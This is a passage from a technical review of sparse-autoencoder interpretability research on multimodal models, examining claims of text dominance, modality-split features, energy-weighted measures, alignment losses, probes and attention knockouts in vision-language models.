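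Mean pooling may also explain part of the lean towards text. A PaliGemma 2 photograph has about twenty times as many tokens as a caption, so pooling dilutes a feature that fires on a single token about twenty times as much in the photograph. Pooling may therefore remove a feature for one small object from a photograph but keep a feature for one particular word in a caption. Over the whole dataset, pooled captions would then activate a wider range of features than pooled photographs, and the count would lean towards text even if the tokens themselves were balanced.

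CLIP and SigLIP 2 would not show this effect, so it could explain part of the difference between the two families of models. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Lanza and colleagues ran their SAE on individual tokens and also found mostly textual features.

### From the number of features to their weight

Feng and colleagues infer from their plot that the representations of multimodal language models are "primarily driven by linguistic information rather than visual information". The plot alone can't support this, because it shows the number of features but not their weight. Suppose an SAE has 90 text features with an energy of 0.01 each and 10 image features with an energy of 0.2 each. Text accounts for 90% of the features but only 31% of the energy (0.9 of 2.9). Each image feature here has 20 times the energy of each text feature, which is far less than the factor of 700 in the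 SAE for SigLIP 2.

A more basic difficulty is that features that respond only to text never activate on a photograph, so they take none of the 50 places that Top-K allows and contribute nothing to the reconstruction. A dictionary could contain 30,000 of them without displacing any visual information from a photograph's embedding. They could compete with visual features only in an input that contains both text and an image, such as a photograph with a question. But the gap to CLIP is also large when the query is a photograph and the candidates are captions, where no input contains both.

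A text feature can also carry visual information. Lanza and colleagues present a textual feature that fires on the phrase "black and white" in answers about old photographs. The model may have extracted this property from the image before passing it to the text tokens. The modality score can't show whether this happened, because it only measures where a feature fires.

Yan and colleagues tested how much modality labels reveal about content, using the 1,024 dimensions of a large CLIP model's embeddings, which they had labelled as image-dominant, text-dominant or shared. Removing the 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. For a text classifier, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.3% without the 554 text-dominant dimensions and to 69.3% without 554 random ones. The labels therefore have some connection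 with content, but removing labelled dimensions lowered accuracy by only about one point more than removing random ones. Single dimensions usually mix several concepts, so SAE features might do better in the same test.

Feng and colleagues argue that CLIP's features with intermediate scores connect the two modalities and help it retrieve well. But in the SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues, these features account for very little of CLIP's energy. Either energy is a poor measure of how much a feature matters for retrieval, or CLIP retrieves well without relying much on these features. In both cases, a plot of how many features have intermediate scores doesn't explain why CLIP does better.

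### The effect of the training mixture

The number of text features also depends on the SAE's training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures of embeddings, from five images per text to five texts per image, for SigLIP 2, SigLIP and CLIP. The share of text features in the dictionary rose with the share of text in the training data. The most active features stayed much the same across all seven mixtures, and each kept responding to the same modality.

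Papadimitriou and colleagues present this result as maps made with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar directions close together on a plane. Each dot is a feature, and its colour shows the modality score. When all dots are the same size, the dominant colour changes with the training data. When dots are sized by energy, the large ones stay in similar places. The maps show the pattern clearly, but not how large the change is, since the researchers do not report how many features switch between text and image.

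This is probably because an SAE has a fixed number of features to distribute. If most of its training vectors are captions, it can reduce the total error by learning separate features for rare kinds of caption. Common features are worth learning from any mixture, because even the smaller modality contains many examples of them.

A count from a single SAE therefore depends on both the model and the SAE's training data. Feng and colleagues' ratio of image to text tokens is unknown, so the data could have biased their counts towards either image or text features. If they used all five captions and did not rebalance the data, it favoured image features in PaliGemma 2, with 256 image tokens for roughly 60 caption tokens, and text features in CLIP, with one image embedding for five caption embeddings. Their result would then be stronger than it looks, because they found a lean towards text features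 in PaliGemma 2 and a fair balance in CLIP.

It is also uncertain how far the experiment applies to tokens, because the hidden states of neighbouring image patches are often alike, and 256 of them may give an SAE much less variety than 256 captions. Repeating the seven mixtures on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL would settle this. If text features were still in the majority at five image tokens per text token, the training data could not be the cause.

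### Measuring text dominance by energy

The most direct improvement would be to weight the density plot by energy, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did with their histograms. Energy should be the mean of $T_i$ and $I_i$, so that the number of captions doesn't affect it. Since the high-energy features hardly change with the training mixture, the result would depend much less on how the SAE was trained. One could also count only the most active features that together hold 99% of the energy and report how many respond to text, images or both.

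A single average would not be enough. If energy is the mean of $T_i$ and $I_i$, the energy-weighted average of the modality score simplifies to

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i\,m_i}{\sum_i E_i} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{\sum_i T_i + \sum_i I_i}$$

The right-hand side compares the total activation on an average text with the total on an average image. If these totals are equal, the result is 0.5, whether all features are shared or half respond only to text and half only to images. A higher value would mean that texts produce more activation overall. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so this alone would not affect search.

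The claim about lost visual information concerns the embeddings of images, and it would be better to examine those alone. A suitable measure is the share of activation on images that comes from features that lean towards text:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i:\,m_i > 0.5} I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

Suppose an SAE has three features. The first has an average activation of 0.3 on text and 0.2 on images, the second 0.5 on text and zero on images, and the third zero on text and 0.6 on images. The first two are more active on text, but they supply only 0.2 of the 0.8 units of activation on images, so $S$ is 25%. The second feature doesn't affect $S$, and shouldn't, because it isn't active on images. If $S$ were high in Qwen3-VL and low in CLIP, that would be evidence that Qwen3-VL represents images largely with features it uses more for text.

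Energy also has a weakness, because a feature that fires equally on every photograph has high energy but can't help tell photographs apart. The high-energy features that Dhimoïla and colleagues found appear to be of this kind, and the researchers describe these features as biases that mark the modality. When they removed all single-modality features from the reconstructed embeddings, the share of queries for which the right answer ranked first changed by about two percentage points or less in five of six contrastive models, but fell by 12.5 points in the smaller CLIP model. Most of these models could therefore lose their highest-energy features with little harm to search.

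Using the variance avoids this weakness. The average squared activation of a feature is the square of its mean plus its variance, and only the variance reflects differences between inputs. A feature that fires at 0.5 on every photograph has an average squared activation of 0.25 and a variance of zero. A feature that fires at 1 on a quarter of the photographs and is inactive on the rest has the same average squared activation, but its variance is about 0.19. Replacing $I_i$ in the formula for $S$ with the variance of the activation on images would show which features distinguish one photograph from another.

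Even a high value would not prove that visual information is missing. A feature for dogs can fire more strongly on captions than on photographs and still distinguish photographs with dogs from those without.

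## Why one concept can appear as two features

An SAE trained on CLIP embeddings may contain one feature that fires on photographs of dogs and another that fires on captions about dogs. Researchers call this a modality split. Few features in Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma 2 have intermediate modality scores. Feng and colleagues treat this as a property of the models, but the SAE could have caused part of the shortage by splitting concepts in this way.

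Splits seem to be common. For each of 65 object categories annotated in COCO, Lee and colleagues looked for the feature that best separated photographs with the object from those without it. They then searched separately for the feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from other captions. In an SAE trained on both modalities, the two searches found the same feature for only 16 categories. Some of the other 49 may not be splits, because several features may separate a category almost equally well, and small differences then determine which one ranks first.

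### A cut-off that favours one modality

Almost all features fire on a single modality, but many of their directions barely separate image embeddings from text embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier by projecting all embeddings onto it and measuring how well the result separated images from texts. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the direction contains no information about modality. The directions with an accuracy near 1 mostly belonged to features with very high energy. Many other directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, had an accuracy close to 0.5.

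They attribute this to the step that makes the activations sparse. Suppose embeddings have three entries. The first is positive for images and negative for texts, the second measures how much the input is about a dog, and the third measures how much it is about grass. A photograph of a dog on grass has the embedding (0.8, 0.5, 0.45), and its caption has (−0.8, 0.5, 0.45). The SAE has four features and keeps the two with the highest raw values.

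| Feature | Direction | Raw value for the photograph | Raw value for the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image marker | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 (kept) | −0.80 |
| Text marker | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.80 | 0.80 (kept) |
| Dog | (0.1, 0.995, 0) | 0.58 (kept) | 0.42 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 (kept) |

The dog direction is almost perpendicular to the axis that separates the modalities. Its slight tilt adds 0.08 to the photograph's raw value and subtracts 0.08 from the caption's. This is enough to make the SAE represent the photograph as a dog and the caption as grass, although both embeddings contain the same amount of each. If this happened across the whole dataset, the dog feature would count as image-only.

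Training would probably continue, because the caption's reconstruction still lacks the dog. The SAE can reduce this error by learning a second dog feature that tilts slightly towards text, such as (−0.1, 0.995, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first. The SAE alone would then have split the concept into two features, even though the model represents it the same way in both modalities.

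Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate the effect with a diagram but do not measure how many features it accounts for. One could test for it by looking at a single-modality feature's raw values on matching inputs from the other modality. If the cut-off causes the split, many of these values should lie just below those that the SAE keeps, and the two features of the pair should point in nearly the same direction.

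### Different directions for images and text

Lee and colleagues measured how far apart these directions are. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so that image and text features could not compete with each other. For the 65 COCO categories, the mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the image feature and the text feature was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. This is much larger than the distance of 0.02 in the dog example, so the cut-off effect cannot explain most of these pairs.

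Two SAEs trained separately differ somewhat by chance. To measure this, Lee and colleagues retrained the SAEs with a different random seed and compared features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6. The mean distance was 0.17 between two image SAEs or two text SAEs, and 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE, so the difference between modalities is much larger than the difference between training runs.

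But the distance shrinks for features that training reproduces reliably. It was 0.34 for pairs in which both features were among the most stable 10%, and 0.27 for the top 5%. Part of the 0.56 may therefore come from directions that the SAEs estimated poorly. The distance may also shrink because contrastive training aligns common concepts better than rare ones, since common concepts contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs. SAEs also learn common concepts most consistently.

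Lee and colleagues also show mathematically why different directions lead to separate features. Suppose there are $n$ concepts, and concept $i$ has the direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in texts, both of length 1. A matching photograph and caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\psi_i$$

They consider the limit in which concepts are so rare that an input hardly ever contains more than one, and an SAE that keeps a single feature per input. If a photograph contains only concept $i$, the SAE chooses the dictionary direction $w_j$ closest to $\phi_i$ and loses whatever part of $\phi_i$ is perpendicular to it. Apart from a constant factor, the total reconstruction error is then

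$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i \Big[\big(1-\max_j (\phi_i^{\top} w_j)^2\big) + \big(1-\max_j (\psi_i^{\top} w_j)^2\big)\Big]$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average squared strength of concept $i$ when it is present. Each bracketed term is zero only if the dictionary contains exactly that direction. A dictionary with $c \ge 2n$ features has room for all $2n$ directions, so it can bring the error to zero by giving each direction its own feature. Nothing in the formula depends on meaning, so the SAE gains nothing by using one feature for both $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$.

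A single feature shared by image and text captures less of the concept than two separate features would. The best shared direction lies halfway between the concept's image and text directions. If the cosine similarity of those two directions is $\rho$, the shared direction loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength in each modality. This loss is 26% at $\rho = 0.489$, the average for the 65 categories, but only 1% at $\rho = 0.98$.

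With fewer than $2n$ features, some directions must share a feature, and the SAE merges those that increase its training loss least when combined. It might merge the direction for dogs in photographs with the one for wolves in photographs rather than the one for dogs in captions. Making the dictionary smaller therefore does not reliably prevent splits.

Trained SAEs can behave differently than they would in this limit of one concept at a time. Lee and colleagues tested an SAE on artificial embeddings built from 2,048 concepts, with about 15 concepts in each embedding on average, far from the limit. The SAE had 8,192 features, twice as many as their result requires, yet it still merged image and text directions that were close but not identical.

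### One dog feature or two

The assumption that the SAE keeps a single feature also rules out another description of the same embeddings. Let $s$, $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose the directions for dogs are

$$\phi = 0.7\,s + 0.71\,a, \qquad \psi = 0.7\,s + 0.71\,b$$

The cosine similarity between $\phi$ and $\psi$ is 0.49, the value Lee and colleagues measured. An SAE can learn $\phi$ and $\psi$ as two features and use one per input, or learn $s$, $a$ and $b$ as three features and use two per input. Both options reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and the dog contributes the same amount to the similarity between photograph and caption. With two features, this contribution comes from a pair of single-modality features, while with three it comes entirely from the shared feature $s$.

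Using $\phi$ and $\psi$ is sparser because it needs fewer active features. This advantage shrinks if many concepts have the same $a$ and $b$, for example because all image embeddings are shifted in the same direction. The SAE then needs only one more active feature per input, however many concepts the input contains.

The distance of 0.511 fits both descriptions. If $a$ accompanies $s$ in every photograph of a dog and appears nowhere else, an SAE trained only on images will learn their sum. One could subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding before training, to see how much of the distance comes from a shift common to all concepts.

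Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a more general result about fully split dictionaries, in which no feature ever fires on both modalities. If such a dictionary reconstructs every embedding from at most K features, and all matching pairs have positive similarity, then there is another dictionary in which the activations of each pair overlap. This second dictionary needs only one more active feature per input, but it may have as many additional features as there are pairs in the dataset. The proof therefore does not show that the shared features would stand for general concepts such as dogs.

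### The equal-energy assumption

Since reconstruction alone does not settle which description is right, Dhimoïla and colleagues add an assumption. If a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same average squared activation on images and on texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i^2]$$

They encourage this with a term in the training loss that rewards similar activations for matching pairs:

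$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{p=1}^{B}\cos\big(z_p^{\text{image}},\, z_p^{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, $z_p$ is the list of all feature activations for one member of pair $p$, and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. The term requires the same features to fire on a photograph and its caption, which is stricter than requiring equal energy. It works only within a narrow range of $\beta$. Below 0.0001 it had almost no effect, and above 0.001 the SAE learned features that fire on every input, which makes all activations similar without representing anything.

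Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the aligned SAE on artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. They measured matching accuracy, the average cosine similarity between the activations of a true feature and those of its learned counterpart. When each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, the standard SAE reached 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. Both explained at least 99% of the variance, so reconstruction error did not reveal that the standard SAE's dictionary was much worse. When the directions differed, the standard SAE scored 0.83 and the aligned one 0.81, which suggests that its additional term does not create false shared features.

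The standard SAE's failure shows that one concept can split into two features even when its directions do not differ. However, a recovery of 0.52 is far from complete, and alignment helped only when the directions nearly coincided. Whether real embeddings resemble this case depends on whether the concept "dog" is modeled as two directions, $\phi$ and $\psi$, or as a single direction $s$ with additions.

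On real embeddings, the alignment term reduced accuracy only slightly. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested it on a million embeddings from each of six contrastive models, and the variance explained fell from 85.9% to 83.7% for the smaller CLIP model and by at most 1.2 percentage points for the others. Lee and colleagues argue that such terms necessarily make an SAE less accurate in exchange for shared features, but they prove this only for one concept and one active feature, where merging two directions 61 degrees apart would lose 26%. Dhimoïla and colleagues' SAEs had 20 active features per input, so other features could represent what the shared one missed, as in the description with $s$, $a$ and $b$.

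### What links images and text

In the aligned SAEs, shared features account for most of the link between images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured this link with the bridge score, which is high for two features that fire together on matching image-text pairs and point in similar directions. They divided the total score for feature pairs with at least one shared feature by the total for pairs of two single-modality features. Alignment raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.23 in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other five models.

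The single-modality features with the most energy were near-copies of one another. In one SAE, the text-only ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 and never fired together. Half of all inputs were texts, and between them these features fired on 46% of all inputs. They therefore act as an offset, adding almost the same vector to nearly every caption. This explains how most of the contrastive models could lose their single-modality features with little harm to search. Some of these features instead respond to things that only one modality has, such as badly cropped pictures.

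Based on their own SAEs, Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that pairs of single-modality features link the two modalities, often in groups. For example, an image feature for surfboards is linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. Dhimoïla and colleagues reject this view and argue that shared features carry the cross-modal information.

Part of the disagreement is about which features to label as shared. Dhimoïla and colleagues call a feature shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy comes from images. They report that moving these limits changes little. The type of SAE matters more, as their comparison on the smaller CLIP model shows. The last column gives the drop in Recall@1 among 256 candidates after they removed all single-modality features.

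| SAE | Variance explained | Bridge ratio, shared to single-modality | Recall@1 lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 78% | 1.98 | 5 |
| BatchTopK | 78% | 0.97 | 5 |
| Matching pursuit | 86% | 0.33 | 22.4 |
| Matching pursuit, aligned | 84% | 4.23 | 12.5 |

BatchTopK is the type of sparse autoencoder that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. Pairs of single-modality features account for about half of its bridge total, which supports their view. Yet removing all of these features lowers recall by only five points, so they contribute much less to the ranking than their bridge scores suggest. This supports Dhimoïla and colleagues on the main point.

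The table gives weaker support for their alignment term. The ordinary Top-K SAE lost less recall than the aligned one, although its reconstructions were also poorer and may have had less recall to lose. With a dictionary eight times as large and 50 active features, the bridge ratio of the unaligned matching-pursuit SAE rose from 0.33 to 1.13. More active features make it easier to represent a concept as a shared part plus an addition, which might offset the extra splitting that Lee and colleagues' result suggests for a larger dictionary.

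Both the model and the SAE therefore contribute to the split. Contrastive models represent the same concept differently in images and in texts, by more than chance can explain. How researchers train the SAE determines whether this difference appears as two separate features or as one shared feature with additions.

### Other ways to reduce the split

Matching pursuit could in principle avoid the cut-off effect. In the example with the dog on grass, it would first choose the image marker for the photograph and the text marker for the caption, and subtract each from its embedding. Both embeddings would then be (0, 0.5, 0.45), so it would choose the dog feature next for both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* offers this as a hypothesis for why its SAEs found more shared features. The comparison on CLIP does not support it, since matching pursuit without alignment had the lowest bridge ratio of the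 four. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two papers used different training data and matching pursuit is also prone to learning near-copies of high-energy features.

Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse term to the loss. For a photograph with activations $z_i$ and its caption with activations $w_i$, this term is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{c}\sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

The sum is 2 if the photograph and the caption activate different features at 1 each, but only 1.41 if they both activate the same feature at 1. Their SAE also learns a separate offset for each modality and subtracts it before encoding. This would remove the first entry in the dog example, which causes the skewed cut-off.

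Lee and colleagues tested this term on CLIP, with mixed results. The reconstruction error rose from 0.090 to 0.105. The share of pictures classified correctly by comparing their SAE activations with the class names rose from 15.7% to 26.6%. But the same feature was best for both photographs and captions in only 5 of the 65 categories, compared with 16 without the term and 18 with the alignment term of Dhimoïla and colleagues.

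Lee and colleagues accept the split and match the features afterwards. They train one SAE per modality, then pair the features whose activations correlate most strongly across matching inputs. This paired the right features for 29 of the 65 categories. In photo-to-caption search using only the SAE activations, Recall@1 was 16.0%, compared with 6.1% for an SAE trained on both modalities. The procedure gives every feature exactly one partner, so it cannot capture cases like the surfboards, where one image feature corresponds to several text features.

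### What carries over to multimodal language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from contrastive models, and both Lee and colleagues and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave generative models to future work. The cut-off effect should also occur in generative models, because it depends on the SAE and not on how the model learned. Feng and colleagues keep only the 50 highest values, so if the hidden states of image tokens and text tokens have different averages, the value for a nearly neutral direction can be among those 50 in one modality but not in the other.

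The mathematical argument about reconstruction does not require contrastive training either. A dictionary of 32,768 features has room for two features for each of 16,384 concepts. But nobody has made the equivalent of the 0.511 measurement on Qwen3-VL or PaliGemma 2. Their usual training has no term that makes the representations of a photograph and its caption more similar, which could leave the directions further apart. On the other hand, the same layers process both kinds of token, and the results of Rajaram and colleagues and of Batra and colleagues suggest that image tokens become more like text as they pass through the model, which could bring the directions closer together.

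There is some direct evidence that the split is incomplete in these models. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on image and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found features that respond to both image regions and words. They then added a training term that encourages each feature to cover a whole region of the picture instead of scattered patches. Although the term applied only to image tokens, the share of features with matching visual and textual descriptions rose by 4.3% at layer 5. In this model too, the number of apparently shared features depends partly on how the SAE is trained. However, this result comes from a layer far from the last one, which Feng and colleagues studied.

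The alignment term is harder to transfer because it needs matching pairs, and an image patch has no matching word. One could instead apply it to whole inputs. This would mean averaging the token activations separately for a photograph and its caption, then rewarding similarity between the two averages.

Splitting by itself cannot explain why text features outnumber image features. Suppose a model has 60 text-only concepts, 40 image-only concepts and 100 shared ones. If the SAE splits every shared concept into one text feature and one image feature, it ends up with 160 text features and 140 image features. Text's share of the single-modality features falls from 60% to 53%. An even split could explain why few features lie in the middle of Feng and colleagues' plot, but it would make the lean towards text look smaller than it is.

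However, this lean toward text could arise because the SAE splits concepts more finely in text than in images. If one image feature for surfboards corresponds to five text features for different ways of describing them, text features will outnumber image features even though both modalities cover the same concept. One could check this with Feng and colleagues' released SAEs by counting how many text features correlate strongly with each image feature across matching photographs and captions. If the typical number is well above one, the extra text features may reflect this finer splitting rather than a lack of visual information.

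## Testing whether visual information is missing or only unused

A model with many text features may still represent images in detail. Feng and colleagues write that text dominance "constrains the capacity to encode visual information", which suggests that some of this information is missing. Elsewhere they call the useful features "severely overshadowed", which implies that the model does contain them.

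The idea that text crowds out images can mean three things. Visual information may be absent from the representation. It may be present but small relative to everything else there. Or it may be present and large enough, but the model does not use it for the task.

### Absent, small or unused

To test whether visual information is missing, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the picture, such as the object it shows, from the model's hidden states. If a linear probe succeeds on new pictures, the information is present. A failure is less conclusive, because the information may be in a form that the probe cannot detect. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes this limitation of its own probes, which received averaged features. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information, so *Co-Occurrence Priors Override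 Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection at construction sites, combines probes with interventions that change the model's internal states.

Search by cosine similarity leaves information in the small components of an embedding nearly unused, because the formula treats every entry the same way and a component's influence depends on its size. Suppose the first entry is the same for all inputs, the second represents dogs, the third represents cats, and the fourth varies for reasons unrelated to the animal. A photograph of a dog has the embedding (10, 1, 0, 2), a caption about a dog has (10, 1, 0, −2), and a caption about a cat has (10, 0, 1, 2). A probe could read the animal perfectly from the second and third entries. Yet the photograph's similarity is 0.92 to the dog caption and 0.99 to the cat caption, so the search ranks the cat caption first. Multiplying the dog and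 cat entries by five would correct the order, with similarities of 0.94 to the dog caption and 0.81 to the cat caption.

A component's size matters less when a model generates text, because later layers can amplify a small component or fail to respond to a large one. The best evidence that a model has visual information but doesn't use it in its answer is a probe that succeeds where the model fails, together with an intervention that makes the model succeed without adding information about the image.

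### Dropping image tokens before pooling

To test the role of image tokens, Feng and colleagues ran the model as usual, then removed the last-layer hidden states of all image tokens and averaged the rest. In a second condition, they removed those of the prompt tokens instead. They used 3,000 queries from two M-BEIR datasets, CIRR and OVEN. A CIRR query is a photograph with a note on how the result should differ, and an OVEN query is a photograph with a question about it. Removing the image tokens hardly changed the results, while removing the prompt tokens made them much worse.

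They take this to support the view that these models project visual information towards the text space instead of combining the two modalities evenly. They think this could make the models worse at encoding what an image shows.

But removing the image tokens' hidden states from the average does not remove everything that came from the image. If the prompt follows the image, the last-layer hidden states for "the same dog on a beach" may contain information about the dog in the photograph, and these states remain in the average.

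The reverse does not hold, because image tokens usually cannot attend to a prompt that comes after them. Removing the prompt tokens therefore deletes the question or requested change, and the search has to run without information about what the user wanted. Even a model that balanced visual and textual information perfectly would probably show this asymmetry.

CIRR could offer a further clue, because its candidates are photographs without captions. Feng and colleagues do not specify whether they removed image tokens from the candidates as well as the queries. If they did, each candidate's embedding came only from instruction and formatting tokens, which are the same words for every photograph, so the embeddings could differ only if these tokens carried information from the image. The four models have a Recall@5 between 4.5% and 9.1% on the full CIRR test, which is poor but far above chance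 among 21,000 candidates. If recall remained at this level after the removal, the text tokens must have contained visual information. If Feng and colleagues changed only the queries, the note alone might have been enough to find some of the right photographs.

The OVEN result is weaker evidence for either reading. On the full test, each of the four models finds a correct candidate for fewer than 1% of queries, or at most about 28 out of 3,000. Unless the smaller test also had fewer candidates, removing the image tokens could hardly have lowered their scores.

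Image tokens may also matter little because many of them are nearly the same for every picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that about 40% of the image tokens entering the language model carry no information specific to the image. Removing these tokens did not lower accuracy. If they stay this uniform until the last layer, they add almost the same vector to every average. But the other 60% are informative, and a single one can encode an object, its colour and printed text before the language model has processed it.

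To separate these explanations, one could embed each query's text twice, once with the photograph in the input and once without it, pooling only the text tokens both times. If retrieval is better with the photograph, the text tokens contain useful visual information.

### What text tokens take in from the image

Other experiments have tested this transfer in generated answers by interfering with attention, the mechanism through which a token takes in information from other tokens. At each layer, the model computes a weight for every token the current one can read, and the weights add up to 1. In an attention knockout, researchers set chosen weights to zero and observe how the answer changes.

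Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. The model had to count objects of a given colour in artificial scenes. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44. Blocking attention only from the answer tokens to the image did not change the accuracy of short answers, apparently because the question tokens already contained the necessary information. A counting test on real photographs gave the same contrast, but there blocking the question tokens lowered accuracy only if the block began before about layer 24.

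The result depends on the kind of answer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking the image during the answer reduced accuracy, especially near the start. The loss disappeared when the prompt listed the colours of all objects. Text tokens therefore do not receive a complete copy of the image. They seem to receive only the information relevant to the question, and the model uses the image again when more is required.

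A general prompt may lead to a broader summary. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that models store global image information in the tokens of prompts such as "describe the image". In models trained from the start to generate both images and text, such as Chameleon, a single token can be crucial. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports a case in which cutting the text off from the end-of-image marker reduced captioning scores to 0.01 and the image classification score to 0.04. Cutting it off from the last image token instead left the classification score at 0.41. The result of Feng and colleagues' experiment on such a model could therefore depend on whether they counted the end marker as part of the image.

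Visual information can also look like textual information by the time it reaches the last layer. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divides the information that predicts an answer into a part specific to vision, a part specific to language and a part that requires both. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, the vision-specific part shrank with depth in all six tasks, while the language-specific part rose sharply in the late layers. This could happen because text tokens came to carry the content of the image, or because the model discarded the image and answered from the text. Knockouts are more informative because this result alone fits both explanations.

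### Attention as a measure of text dominance

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured text dominance without an SAE. Their Modality Dominance Index compares the attention that an average text token and an average image token receive while the model writes its answer:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

$A_T$ and $A_O$ are the total attention to the text and image tokens of the input, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of those tokens. An index of 1 means equal attention per token. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images that excludes questions a model can answer from the text alone. The index was 2.26 in the first two layers, 21.12 in the middle two and 33.10 in the last two.

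The index of 33 mostly reflects how many more image tokens than text tokens there were. The average input had 3,584 image tokens and about 119 text tokens, a ratio of 30 to 1, so the index would be about 30 even if the whole image and the whole text received equal attention. The image's share of the attention to the input fell from 95% in the first two layers to 54.4% in the last two. Attention shifted towards text, but the image still received more than half.

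Wu and colleagues showed that increasing the number of tokens can itself raise the index. When they repeated an audio model's sound tokens ten times, the late-layer index rose from 1.16 to 8.70, although the repetition added no new information. They attribute text dominance largely to such redundancy, which spreads attention thinly over many similar tokens. Depth alone does not explain the pattern, since the index in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 92.21 in the middle layers to 24.46 in the last ones.

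The index is also weak evidence of how well a model uses an image. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, either at random or by dropping those that received the least attention in the vision encoder. The late-layer index fell from 15.63 to about 3.5 in both cases. Accuracy fell from 33.2% to 30.3% with random removal but rose to 33.7% with attention-based removal. The two versions thus had nearly the same index but different amounts of useful visual information.

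Wu and colleagues also sorted the questions by index and compared accuracy with and without the image. In the fifth of questions with the highest index, the image raised accuracy from 10% to 30%. In the lowest fifth, accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. They conclude that the model attends least to images when they matter most. But the model also benefited most from the image when its attention per token was most skewed towards text. All the accuracies are multiples of five, so each group may have contained as few as 20 questions, in which case the 20-point gain would come from four answers.

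Attention weights also have a more general limitation. A token that receives little attention can still have a large effect if the vector it passes on is large, and attention to a question token may retrieve visual information that the token collected earlier. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their index as a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure. It does not show whether visual information is absent, small or unused.

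### Probes compared with answers

Probes give much clearer evidence that the visual information is not missing. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT and trained linear probes on them to recognise the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. At layers throughout the model, the probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of dedicated vision models. Information about the main object's class therefore remains after both the language model's processing and the averaging.

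Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same direction to represent a pictured object and its name. When they added directions to the image tokens, those derived from pictures changed the model's description, but those derived from words worked no better than random ones. This is evidence against a simple form of the idea that the model translates images into text, at least in the layers where it still uses the image tokens.

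In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding corresponding points in two images. The models' answers were often close to chance, even though the encoders' representations were good enough to solve the tasks. Probes on the visual representations at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the language model had not destroyed the information.

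To find the cause, Fu and colleagues tried learning a better prompt, which helped only a little. They also trained the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and training the language model brought the largest improvement. They conclude that the language model makes poor use of the visual information it receives and relies instead on biases, such as a bias toward certain answer letters.

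A comparison on documents and charts supports this conclusion. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B yes-or-no questions and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the right answer from the last token. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best probe and of the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%.

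| Task | Best probe | Answers | Answers after fine-tuning all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8 | 68.0 | 92.3 |
| Spelling of a word | 79.8 | 54.4 | 68.1 |
| Parts of a page | 92.9 | 66.5 | 83.4 |
| Comparisons in a chart | 70.5 | 63.3 | 66.5 |

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on roughly 75,000 to 100,000 examples of each task, while the untuned model had only an instruction. Kawasaki and colleagues also selected questions that a smaller version of the model got wrong, which further favours the probes. The last column removes much of the training advantage because it shows results after the model was fine-tuned. For parts of a page, fine-tuning raised answer accuracy by 17 points while the best probe stayed at 92.9%, so the model had learned to use information that was already available. For charts, even the probe did little better than the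 model's answers, so the information needed for these chart comparisons may be missing or difficult to read.

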